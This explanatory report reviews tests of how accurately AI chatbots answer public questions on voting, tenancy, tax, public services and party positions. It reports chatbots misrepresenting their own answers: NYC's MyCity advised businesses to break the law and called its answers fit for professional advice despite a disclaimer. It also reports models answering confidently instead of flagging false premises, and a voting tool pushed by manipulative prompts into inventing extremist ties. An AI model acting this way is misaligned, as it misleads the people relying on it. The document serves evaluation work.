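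These differences make the trend since 2024 hard to measure. OpenAI's models were inaccurate in about 20% of answers in January 2024 and 8.2% in October 2025. They made no errors in 160 written answers in early 2026, but ChatGPT was wrong or outdated one time in ten that October. That increase probably reflects harder questions or stricter grading more than a worse chatbot. Models have very likely become more accurate since 2024, though by how much is uncertain. They now search the web routinely, and no recent test of voting procedures has found an overall error rate near 51%. The AI Democracy Projects published their questions, answers and ratings, so a tester could measure the improvement more directly by updating the correct answers and asking today's chatbots the same 26 questions.

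## What tests of answers about laws and public services have found

Chatbots invent court cases far less often than they did in 2023, but they also make other legal errors. In tests with ordinary people's questions, they have given rules from the wrong place, left out exceptions, and answered confidently when they should first have asked for more facts. Governments that run their own chatbots have had very different results. New York City closed its chatbot after it told businesses to break the law, while the UK government measured 90% accuracy before releasing its own.

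### How a legal answer can fail

In an invented example, a tenant in Marlow County asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit. State law allows 21 days, or 45 if the landlord sends an itemised list of repairs. A chatbot can answer this question incorrectly in at least five ways.

| Failure | The chatbot's answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or statute | A 2019 ruling requires landlords to pay within ten days. | No such ruling exists. |
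| Misrepresented source | Section 12 of the housing code entitles you to triple the deposit if payment is late. | Section 12 is real but only sets the deadline. |
| Repealed rule | The landlord has 30 days. | The legislature changed this to 21 days last year. |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The landlord has 14 days. | That is the law in a neighbouring state. |
| Missing exception | The landlord must pay within 21 days. | The landlord has 45 days after sending a list of repairs. |

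Checking whether a cited source exists will catch only invented sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should ask whether the source can support the claim, given its jurisdiction, date and legal status. A blog post, a dissenting opinion and a statute may all discuss rental deposits, but only the statute binds the landlord.

### Invented court cases

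Much of the early evidence comes from two studies by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models about real US court cases, including what the courts had decided. For some of the harder questions, they looked for contradictions between two of a model's own answers instead of checking the answers against the case. That check misses mistakes a model makes in both answers, so their error rates are minimums. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested research tools sold to lawyers, which search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if its source did not support it.

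*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time in one study, and that legal research tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries in another. Both rates include misdescriptions of real cases as well as invented cases. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure how much searching helps.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used newer models and a narrower definition. The researchers gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had once been the default for free users, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in legal databases. They counted a citation as failed if the case didn't exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. About 25% failed for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o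 from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025.

Even these lower rates matter in a long document. If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The true error rates are higher, because a real case passed even if the model misdescribed it. OpenAI has since replaced all eight models, so the figures are better evidence that newer models don't always improve than of how current ones perform.

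Courts are seeing more of these errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. But the count also rises when more people use chatbots and when courts look harder for errors, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invent cases.

Models seem to cite statutes more accurately than precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the sources that older models cited in exam answers. The models invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents they cited, compared with 14.8% of the laws. This is mildly good news for the public, since everyday questions about rent, tax and benefits depend more on statutes and official guidance than on precedents.

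Testers can check whether a chatbot invents statutes by asking about provisions that don't exist. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) does this with Saudi and EU data protection law, and the correct answer is that there is no such provision. A tester of a housing chatbot could ask which section lets tenants deduct their moving costs from the rent when no section does.

### From lawyers' questions to the public's

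Some findings from tests that use lawyers' questions also apply to the public. A model that misstates a statute to a lawyer will probably misstate it to a tenant, and searching official sources reduces errors for both without eliminating them. Among the public, the rates at which chatbots invent cases matter mainly to people who represent themselves in court, because others seldom ask for precedents. Lawyers' questions tend to include the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a chatbot notices that one is missing.

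In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) collected 65 US court cases in which someone without a law licence had given legal advice, often on immigration, foreclosure or family law. They retold each victim's situation in the first person, added requests for advice and documents, and gave these prompts to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. The models gave legal advice of the kind that US states generally reserve for lawyers in 58.4% of responses. This figure includes correct advice about someone's own situation, so it is not an error rate.

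Four lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each and found serious faults in the advice:

- After a car accident, chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries, which people often fail to mention.
- Some listed too few documents for an immigration application, which officials could then reject.
- When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as bankruptcy without first finding out whether the person could afford to keep the house.

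The review shows what can go wrong but not how often. It covered only 40 conversations, some with small and outdated models, and the lawyers could see how the researchers had labelled each one. The lawyers also judged the chatbots against good legal service, which many people with these problems can't afford.

Escher and colleagues also conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Referrals fell more clearly between a chatbot's first and second replies, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A test that asks only one question per conversation will therefore overstate how often a chatbot recommends a lawyer.

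Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured error rates for housing law. They wrote 2,000 questions about renting in the Australian state of New South Wales and kept 300 for the final test. Two legal experts graded the answers from five versions of a system, each with one more safeguard than the last. An answer counted as a serious failure if, for example, it misstated the law in a way that mattered, applied rules from the wrong jurisdiction, gave an unsupported deadline, left out something that was dangerous to omit, or was given when the system should have asked a question or referred the user elsewhere.

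| Version of the system | Correct outcome | Serious failure | Claims the cited source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search and answer | 82.3% | 20.7% | 70.2% |
| Also checks that sources fit the place and type of tenancy | 83.0% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Also builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| Also checks claims against the cited sources | 83.7% | 8.0% | 91.2% |
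| Can also ask for facts, decline or refer | 84.0% | 5.7% | 92.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but serious failures fell by almost three quarters. The basic version reached the wrong outcome in 53 of the 300 answers and had serious failures in 62, so at least nine answers that an accuracy score would count as right had serious failures.

The final rate of 5.7% is more than ten times the 0.5% limit proposed earlier for questions about deadlines and eligibility, although Liang and colleagues define a serious failure more broadly. All five versions used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But Liang and colleagues note that real renters' accounts are messier than the test questions.

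In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) covered many more subjects, including benefits, tax and immigration. They had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on GOV.UK, the UK government's website, imitating the style of online forums. They tested 11 models without web search. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, combining the number and the share of its claims that the official answer supported.

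Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The typical answer scored higher than the average. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of its answers scored very badly. When given no examples to imitate, ten of the 11 models declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions, so people who received bad answers would rarely have been warned.

The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained about 17 more claims than the official ones, which averaged 500 characters. Its median score of 0.92 is possible only if the judge, again Llama 3.1 8B, marked at least 86% of an answer's claims as supported by that short text. Either the answers were very repetitive or the judge counted unsupported claims as supported. Like other scores based on counting supported claims, this one can also be high when an answer leaves out a deadline.

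Tax questions often require arithmetic as well as knowledge of the rules. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax software company Column Tax, gave models all the information needed to complete US federal tax returns. The models misused tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged who was eligible for tax breaks. They got 15% to 20% more returns right when graders allowed a difference of $5. Column Tax concludes that people still need conventional tax software, though it has a commercial interest in that finding and the models date from mid-2025. But a taxpayer who types a short question into a chatbot will usually leave out some of the facts that the test supplied.

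### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions from more than 2,000 official web pages. Two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions that a small business owner might ask, and reported in March 2024 that its answers would lead businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot replied that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, although landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

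The chatbot's answers also varied. When a lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if the landlord didn't make repairs, it replied with a firm no. When reporters asked the same question twice in the same words, both replies were very different from the one the lawyer received.

Earlier that month, Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, had mentioned Air Canada's liability for its chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." After the report, Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still told a reporter that its answers were suitable for professional business advice.

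The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By February 4 the city had taken it down.

The reporters were looking for failures and did not measure an error rate. But the rules on tips, cash and the minimum wage are basic, and the city could have found these errors before launch with a few dozen questions and an answer key.

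### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government tested its chatbot for more than two years before releasing it widely. The Government Digital Service (2024), which runs GOV.UK, began with three internal phases in which experts graded answers and staff tried to make the system misbehave. Next, a dozen outside users tried it, and then 1,000 did. About 70% of them found the answers useful, but Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports that the pilot revealed accuracy problems that needed fixing before a wider release.

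In the first of two public pilots that followed, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest measurement. Experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers graded inaccurate were correct but covered only part of the question.

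GOV.UK Chat answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, then of every 1,000 in-scope questions, about 792 received an accurate answer, 88 a faulty or incomplete one, and 120 none. The Government Digital Service does not report how many of the faulty or incomplete answers were false or could have made someone lose money or a legal right, so the figures can't show whether the chatbot would meet a limit on serious errors. The Service also reports that GOV.UK Chat beats popular consumer chatbots on questions about government, but gives no scores for those chatbots.

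User ratings were a poor guide to this progress. In the app study, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These ratings were almost the same as in the pilot with 1,000 users, although accuracy had risen since the earliest tests. The percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses the study lists, so their margins of error are about 13 and 14 percentage points.

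Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria that guided the work:

- answers stay within the GOV.UK pages the system retrieved;
- they address the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly;
- every fact matches GOV.UK;
- no necessary detail is missing;
- performance is consistent;
- the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low.

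Each new version had to improve at least one of these without making another worse. When GOV.UK had no complete answer, the chatbot was supposed to give a partial one and say it was incomplete, or not answer. The developers also set up automatic monitoring that sends possible problems to staff. But they published no minimum score for release, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% met a target.

In May 2026 the government opened the chatbot to everyone who signs in to the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). People have to opt in, and the app encourages them to check the answers.

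### Whether models admit missing or faulty information

Experts at the City of Amsterdam, asked what they wanted from a language model, said it could fail to answer if it was honest about its limits. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 31 models on this kind of honesty as well as on factual knowledge. For the honesty test, the researchers wrote 530 prompts in Dutch that a model should not simply answer. Some contained a false premise, such as a question about the first female prime minister of the Netherlands, which has never had one. Others left out necessary information or asked about events too recent to be in the model's training data. Three language models, which the researchers had checked against human graders, judged whether each reply acknowledged the problem.

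| Share of replies that acknowledged the problem | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| Missing information | 28% | 30% | 56% |
| Information may be out of date | 10% | 61% | 66% |
| Needs narrow expertise | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Needs images, sound or other non-text content | 1% | 51% | 20% |
| Average | 14% | 43% | 41% |

GPT-5 had the highest score for factual knowledge, 0.76 out of 1, but was among the worst at admitting a problem. Samson and colleagues suggest that companies are training newer models to be helpful in ways that reward confident answers. For a public service, the results for false premises and missing information matter most, because people often misunderstand a rule or don't know which facts it depends on.

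The average is less informative. No model acknowledged its limits on more than 12% of the prompts about narrow expertise, so those prompts hardly distinguish one model from another. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down to its lowest level and gave the models no search. A chatbot that can search has less need to admit that it doesn't know about recent events, though it won't find a tenant's moving date or a claimant's income that way.

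The factual score is also a weak measure of legal accuracy because it comes from general-knowledge quizzes translated from English, with no questions written about Dutch law or Amsterdam's services. A city choosing a model would need to add its own questions about local rules, including some with a false premise or a missing fact. It would also need to test the model with the search and reasoning settings that residents would use.

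## What tests of explanations of party positions and policy have found

Current models explain a party's position well when they have one clear statement of it. They do worse when their sources are vague or contradict each other. Chatbots have also done badly at matching voters with parties. An explanation can mislead even when it contains no false statements.

### How a summary of true statements can mislead

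Before the 2025 Dutch election, the Socialist Party (SP) opposed a measure about police and protesters. It gave its reasons in three short sentences: demonstrating is a basic right, everyone may attend, and the police may not arbitrarily register those who do. A chatbot could summarise this in several ways.

| Version | Summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The SP opposes the measure. It says everyone may attend protests and the police may not register people arbitrarily. | Keeps the position and the reasons |
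| Selective | The SP considers protest a basic right. | Leaves out the police, the point on which parties differ |
| Softened | The SP has reservations about police registering protesters. | Turns opposition into mild concern |
| Overstated | The SP fiercely opposes any surveillance that could restrict protest. | Extends an objection to arbitrary registration to all such surveillance |
| Falsely certain | With the SP in government, the police will stop registering protesters. | Turns a position into a prediction |

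The selective summary is entirely true and the softened one is hard to call false, so a grader who checked only for false statements would probably pass both. To catch these faults, graders need the party's own words and separate questions about omissions, strength of wording and certainty.

The overstated version is closely based on a real one. Peters and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the parties' reasons in a standard format for their test, and told it not to invent policy arguments. Its version of the SP's three sentences ended with the claim that the party fiercely resists every form of surveillance that could limit the right to protest.

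### What party questionnaires can settle

The SP's statement comes from StemWijzer, a Dutch website that helps voters compare parties. Germany's equivalent is the Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education has published for major elections since 2002. For the 2025 federal election, a team that included researchers and young voters wrote 38 policy statements. Each party answered "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and could add a short justification. Voters respond to the same statements, and the website ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the voter's.

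These replies make a good answer key because every party answers the same questions in its own name shortly before the election. But they show only what a party says it wants. For example, one Wahl-O-Mat statement was about raising the minimum wage to €15 an hour by 2026. A grader can use the key to check which parties agreed, but not whether the increase would reduce employment. Answering that requires a forecast, and economists can reach different ones from the same data. A tester can still check whether a chatbot's answer identifies who made a forecast, describes it correctly and mentions serious disagreement.

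### Early tests against the questionnaires

Models from 2023 could already identify many party positions. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, asked two models from the company Mistral how 27 parties had answered a 30-statement questionnaire for the European Parliament election. Without added context, the better model was right 82% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. The only answers scored were agreement and disagreement, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

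Web search raised the better model's average by about three percentage points. Giving the model a passage that experts had picked from the party's own programme or statements raised it to 91%. This removed about half of the errors, but the rest remained even with the right text supplied.

Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested two AI tools made for German voters. They asked wahl.chat, which searches party manifestos, for five parties' positions on all 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings. Its answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases but was the opposite in only 5.5%. In the other mismatches, either the party or the tool was neutral. The second tool, WAHLWEISE, differed from the parties more than half the time, and manipulative prompts led it to invent ties to right-wing extremism. Peters and colleagues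 put the deviations found in such earlier tests at 25% to 54%, far above the 5.5% of wahl.chat answers that reversed a party's position.

One of wahl.chat's reversals apparently came from a small misreading, in which it confused allowing something with preferring it. The liberal party FDP agreed with the statement that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The tool cited the party's support for climate-friendly technology and inferred that the party might oppose the exclusive use of fossil fuels. When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, it put "No" in front of the same tentative reasoning. The tool guessed in this case, although one of its makers, Michel Schimpf, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, that it tells users when it can't find a party's answer.

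A model's own political leaning doesn't necessarily predict which parties it will misreport. Dormuth and colleagues also pushed three models to give their own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat statements. These matched the Greens' answers most often, at 79% on average, and the far-right AfD's least often, at about 30%. Yet wahl.chat, which runs on an OpenAI model, misreported the Greens' positions most often (32%) and the AfD's least often (21%). With only 38 statements per party, that difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the tool was less accurate about parties whose answers differed more from the models'.

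### Polistemics and its six conditions

Polistemics, the 2026 benchmark by Peters and colleagues, tests how a model explains a position as well as whether it picks the right side. It contains 485 positions from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, covering seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections. In May and June 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to explain each one briefly. They supplied the evidence themselves, so a bad web search could not affect the results. A panel of three model judges then answered yes-or-no questions about each explanation, grouped into three measures:

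- **Faithfulness:** The answer gives the position and main content of the evidence. It does not invent claims, merge opposing positions or borrow from irrelevant passages.
- **Impartiality:** The answer does not praise or criticise the party's position, add loaded language, soften the party's own language or present its opinions as facts.
- **Calibration:** The answer is definite when the evidence is clear and admits the limits of the evidence when it is not.

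The researchers varied the evidence in six ways. The scores below are averages across the three models for Germany.

| Condition | Evidence the model receives | What it should do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One clear passage | State the position | 97% |
| Noisy | The clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Ignore the others | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | A clear passage that gives the party an opponent's position | Report what the passage says | Within 1 point of baseline |
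| Absent | No passage | Say that evidence is missing, and not answer from memory | 86% |
| Vague | A passage on the topic that never reveals the position | Say that the position is unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory | Two passages with opposite positions | Report both and point out the conflict | 80% |

These scores are averages over many checks, so 97% is not the share of faultless explanations.

To find conflicting passages, Peters and colleagues calculated how far apart the parties are. They counted "disagree" as 0, "neutral" as 0.5 and "agree" as 1. For parties P and Q with answers p and q on n shared statements:

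Distance = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n

Two parties that took opposite sides on 8 of 38 statements and gave the same answer on the rest would be 8/38 apart, or about 0.21. The researchers took the second passage for the contradictory condition from the closest party that disagreed on the issue, to make the conflict plausible, and used the most distant one for the counterfactual condition.

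The high counterfactual score is reassuring only if the source is reliable. A model scored well by repeating the position in the supplied passage, even though the party does not hold that position. A chatbot that found a false voter guide might repeat it just as faithfully. Testers should score faithfulness to the source separately from agreement with the party's official answer.

When the passage was vague, the models stated this only 61% of the time, and about a quarter of their answers added claims the passage did not contain. When two passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first and ignored the second. Claude mentioned both but did not fully cover either. The first passage tended to match the party's real position, so the models may have relied on training data about the party rather than the order of the passages. They did not show this preference in the Dutch test.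 Swapping the passages would help separate the two explanations.

Claude had the highest overall score for Germany (91.8%), followed by GPT-5.4 (91.3%) and Qwen (86.6%). The ranking was the same in the Dutch test, but the scores were higher. Claude and GPT-5.4 nearly tied overall but had different weaknesses, which were clearest when the researchers supplied no evidence.

### Admitting a gap and answering anyway

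When given no evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. Both almost always acknowledged that evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. If each such answer failed two of the three checks used in this condition, Claude answered from memory about a quarter of the time and Qwen about two fifths.

Of these answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's actual position. The instructions told the models to say when the evidence lacked an answer, but did not forbid them to use what they already knew. A voter might reasonably prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer. But the models' training data probably ran until close to the elections, which would have helped them answer correctly, and their memory will become less reliable as parties change their positions. A tester should record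 whether the chatbot gave a warning, whether it then answered, and whether the answer was right, because a single score hides these differences.

### Differences between parties

With clear evidence, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the evidence was poor. Averaged over the conditions, the highest- and lowest-scoring parties were 4.7 percentage points apart for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The largest gap occurred when Qwen had no evidence. It scored 28 points lower for the Left Party than for the others, mainly because it answered from memory more often.

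Models also handled newer parties differently. When passages about BSW, a German party founded in 2024, contradicted each other, the models typically merged them into one position instead of pointing out the conflict. Peters and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned little about a party may miss contradictions in the evidence, while one that has learned a lot may rely too much on what it learned. They infer this from the pattern of answers and did not measure what the models had learned. The results for BSW are also less certain because the party gave reasons for only 17 of the 38 statements.

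The models were generally impartial, averaging 98% in Germany, but they sometimes toned down a party's language. This varied most for the AfD and the Left Party. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's impartiality score improved the most. The evidence was otherwise the same, so the party's name probably affected how the models described its views. The Dutch test showed a similar but weaker pattern, and only when the models answered in English.

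### How far to trust the Polistemics scores

No person checked the judges' verdicts, which Peters and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The judges' instructions also stated which position the evidence supported, or that it supported none. If a passage meant to be vague still revealed the position, the judges might have marked a correct answer as overconfident.

The judges' repeated verdicts on softened language differed 18.2% of the time. The evidence was also worded more strongly than the parties' own text, because Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten it. The rewriting made the typical German passage 1.6 times as long and the typical Dutch one 2.2 times as long, and more than doubled the frequency of words such as "absolutely" and "extremely". A model that toned down the rewritten SP passage could therefore have come closer to the party's own words and still failed the check. Passages that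 were lengthened more were no more likely to fail, which suggests that the rewriting doesn't explain the differences between parties, but it still makes the overall rate of softening hard to interpret.

The scoring also gives a minor unsupported detail the same weight as an invented central argument. The test asked each model each question once, in a fixed wording and without follow-ups.

### Asking which party to vote for

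Recommending a party is harder than explaining one position, because a chatbot has to compare a voter's views with those of every party. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, the Dutch data protection authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat before the October 2025 election and asked them for voting advice.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. The test used the same number of voter profiles for each of the 15 parties in parliament, so these two would together have come first in about 13%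 of cases if the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party. The chatbots almost never recommended some parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched theirs exactly.

This is strong evidence against using those chatbots to choose a party, but it doesn't show why they chose wrongly. They may have misremembered the smaller parties' positions, or known them and compared them badly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks chatbots pick a party that seems a safe choice for one side of politics and struggle to distinguish between similar parties. A tester could find out by asking the chatbot for every party's position on each issue, then calculating the best match from its answers. If that calculation gave the right party but the chatbot recommended another, the error would be in the chatbot's comparison.

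### Questions about policy in the news

People also ask about policies without naming a party, which makes it easier for a chatbot to present one side's claim as fact. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers many such questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

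| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Any of the problems tested | 45% |

The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots. Gemini's higher rate was mostly due to sourcing. It often claimed to have used a particular broadcaster's material without linking to any. The test may have encouraged this fault, because every prompt included a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

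The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, which could reflect the language, the available sources or how strictly the journalists graded. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The models tested are now old, and the BBC's own share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

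The examples are more useful to a tester than the headline rate. When asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. Gemini wrote that a change in UK law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned only their sale and supply. In Polistemics, every question asked for a named party's position, which made it easy for the model to attribute the view to that party. Its high impartiality scores may not hold for questions like the one about tariffs.

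### Summaries of bills and debates

An explanation of what a bill would change can be checked against the bill's text. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training models for specialised work, includes a test with 3,269 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. The model reads the full text of each bill and summarises its main provisions, purposes and implications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares this summary with a reference summary and grades it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucinations.

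The reference summary makes omissions easier to detect, but the judge may miss an exception that both summaries leave out. The bills come from BillSum, a public collection that predates today's models, so a model may have seen both the bill and its summary in training. A tester should add recent bills and list the provisions that matter to the people affected, such as who qualifies, when the rule starts and what it costs. The "implications" need a separate check because the text of a bill can't prove a prediction about rents or jobs.

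Summaries of debates have to represent many speakers fairly in a small space. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates, then compared what each summary attributed to each speaker with the original speech. Common automatic scores can miss serious errors, because a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support still uses mostly the same words.

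The summaries represented speakers less accurately if they spoke in the middle of a debate or in a language other than English, and represented left-of-centre parties more accurately than others. The parties' results differed mainly because the summaries left out speakers' points rather than distorted them. A test that checked only the statements in the summary would therefore have missed most of this bias. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tests for a related kind of omission by checking whether a summary keeps the reasons speakers gave for and against each proposal.

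Cunningham and colleagues found that telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Speaking in the middle was less of a disadvantage when the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the summaries. The gaps between parties and languages remained.

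## Reducing errors and deciding whether to release

Developers can reduce a chatbot's errors by having it search official pages, use a maintained data feed, look up addresses exactly, link to election officials, or decline to answer when unsure. The evidence is strongest for searching and declining, which researchers have tested in experiments. The evidence for the other remedies comes mostly from observing chatbots fail without them. Whichever remedies a developer chooses, someone still has to measure the remaining errors and decide whether they are few enough for release.

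### Answering from official pages

In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched the web for those answers. But this correlation doesn't show that skipping the search made the answers incomplete, since weaker models may skip it more often, or models may skip it on questions that are hard for other reasons. To measure the effect of searching, a tester can ask the same model the same questions with search on and off.

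Once a model has searched, extra citations don't seem to make its answers more accurate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but GPT-5.5 gave about three citations per ordinary answer and Gemini gave about nine.

The randomised BallotBot experiment compared a chatbot that drew on California's official guide with the guide itself. Besides the better answers to in-depth questions, Ash and colleagues found that the chatbot made information seem easier to find for those who knew least. It had no clear effect on whether or how people said they voted. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can help people learn from an official text, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot was wrong. The Australian tenancy study comes closer to measuring this. It found that serious failures fell from 20.7% to 5.7% as the researchers added checks to a basic search.

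A chatbot that relies on official pages also depends on their quality. Rawte and colleagues scored states' voter FAQs on how well they inform voters, giving California's 0.7, Massachusetts' 0.41 and Georgia's 0.13. Yet in ISD's test two years later, chatbots' answers about Georgia had the lowest error rate, so a poor FAQ doesn't necessarily lead to poor answers. Chatbots can use other pages, and Georgia may have improved its own.

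### Using a maintained data feed

A data feed gives the chatbot facts that an organisation has already collected and checked, so the model doesn't have to pick the right web page. Democracy Works (2026) offers one that includes voting locations, ID requirements and ballot information. It works with state and local officials and passes on late changes, such as a polling place that moves on Election Day. The feed covers elections from federal to school board level, but only for jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people. It may therefore miss a small town's own elections, which are also the ones the web covers worst.

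The main evidence against relying on such partnerships is the Washington Post's test, in which Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in voter guides from ChatGPT and Claude after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they would use Democracy Works' data. But an announced feed can't improve answers until it is live. In April, Anthropic promised only a banner with a link. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on October 15 that Claude would start answering from the data later that month. OpenAI announced on October 20 that its feed was live, and Richardson wrote on September 9 that Google was still rolling out its data.

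| Test | When | Data feeds at the time |
|---|---|---|
| States United | September 2025 to February 2026 | The companies had not yet announced their 2026 feeds |
| ISD | Mid-June 2026 | OpenAI had announced its feed for the autumn. Anthropic had only a banner on Claude.ai, and ISD used the developer interface |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Google was rolling out its data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's feeds may have started partway through |
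| Washington Post | Published October 2026 | The same, but the reporters may have collected the guides before the feeds were live |

None of these tests measured the effect of a working feed. The Post's results show that voters could not rely on a partnership announcement, but they don't show that the data failed. The Post also asked mainly about districts and candidates, while OpenAI describes its feed as covering registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements.

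A tester can measure a feed's effect by asking the same questions before and after it starts, including some it doesn't cover. Suppose the error rate falls from 12% to 3% on covered questions and from 15% to 14% on the others. About one point of the nine-point improvement on covered questions would likely have happened anyway, so the feed probably accounts for the other eight.

Good sources alone do not make a chatbot accurate. Amazon told the Post that Alexa draws on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. Alexa still often named the wrong House district, and it wrongly listed Chuck Schumer's Senate seat in New York as up for election in 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues add that companies tend to form partnerships with such sources before major national elections, which does little for primaries, local elections and off-years.

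### Looking up addresses and districts

Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should work out which district an address is in. It can ask for the full street address, convert it to a point on a map and find the official district boundary that contains the point. A ZIP code is not enough, because some ZIP codes cross district lines. The software should then insert the district directly into the answer, so the model can't change it while rewriting the text.

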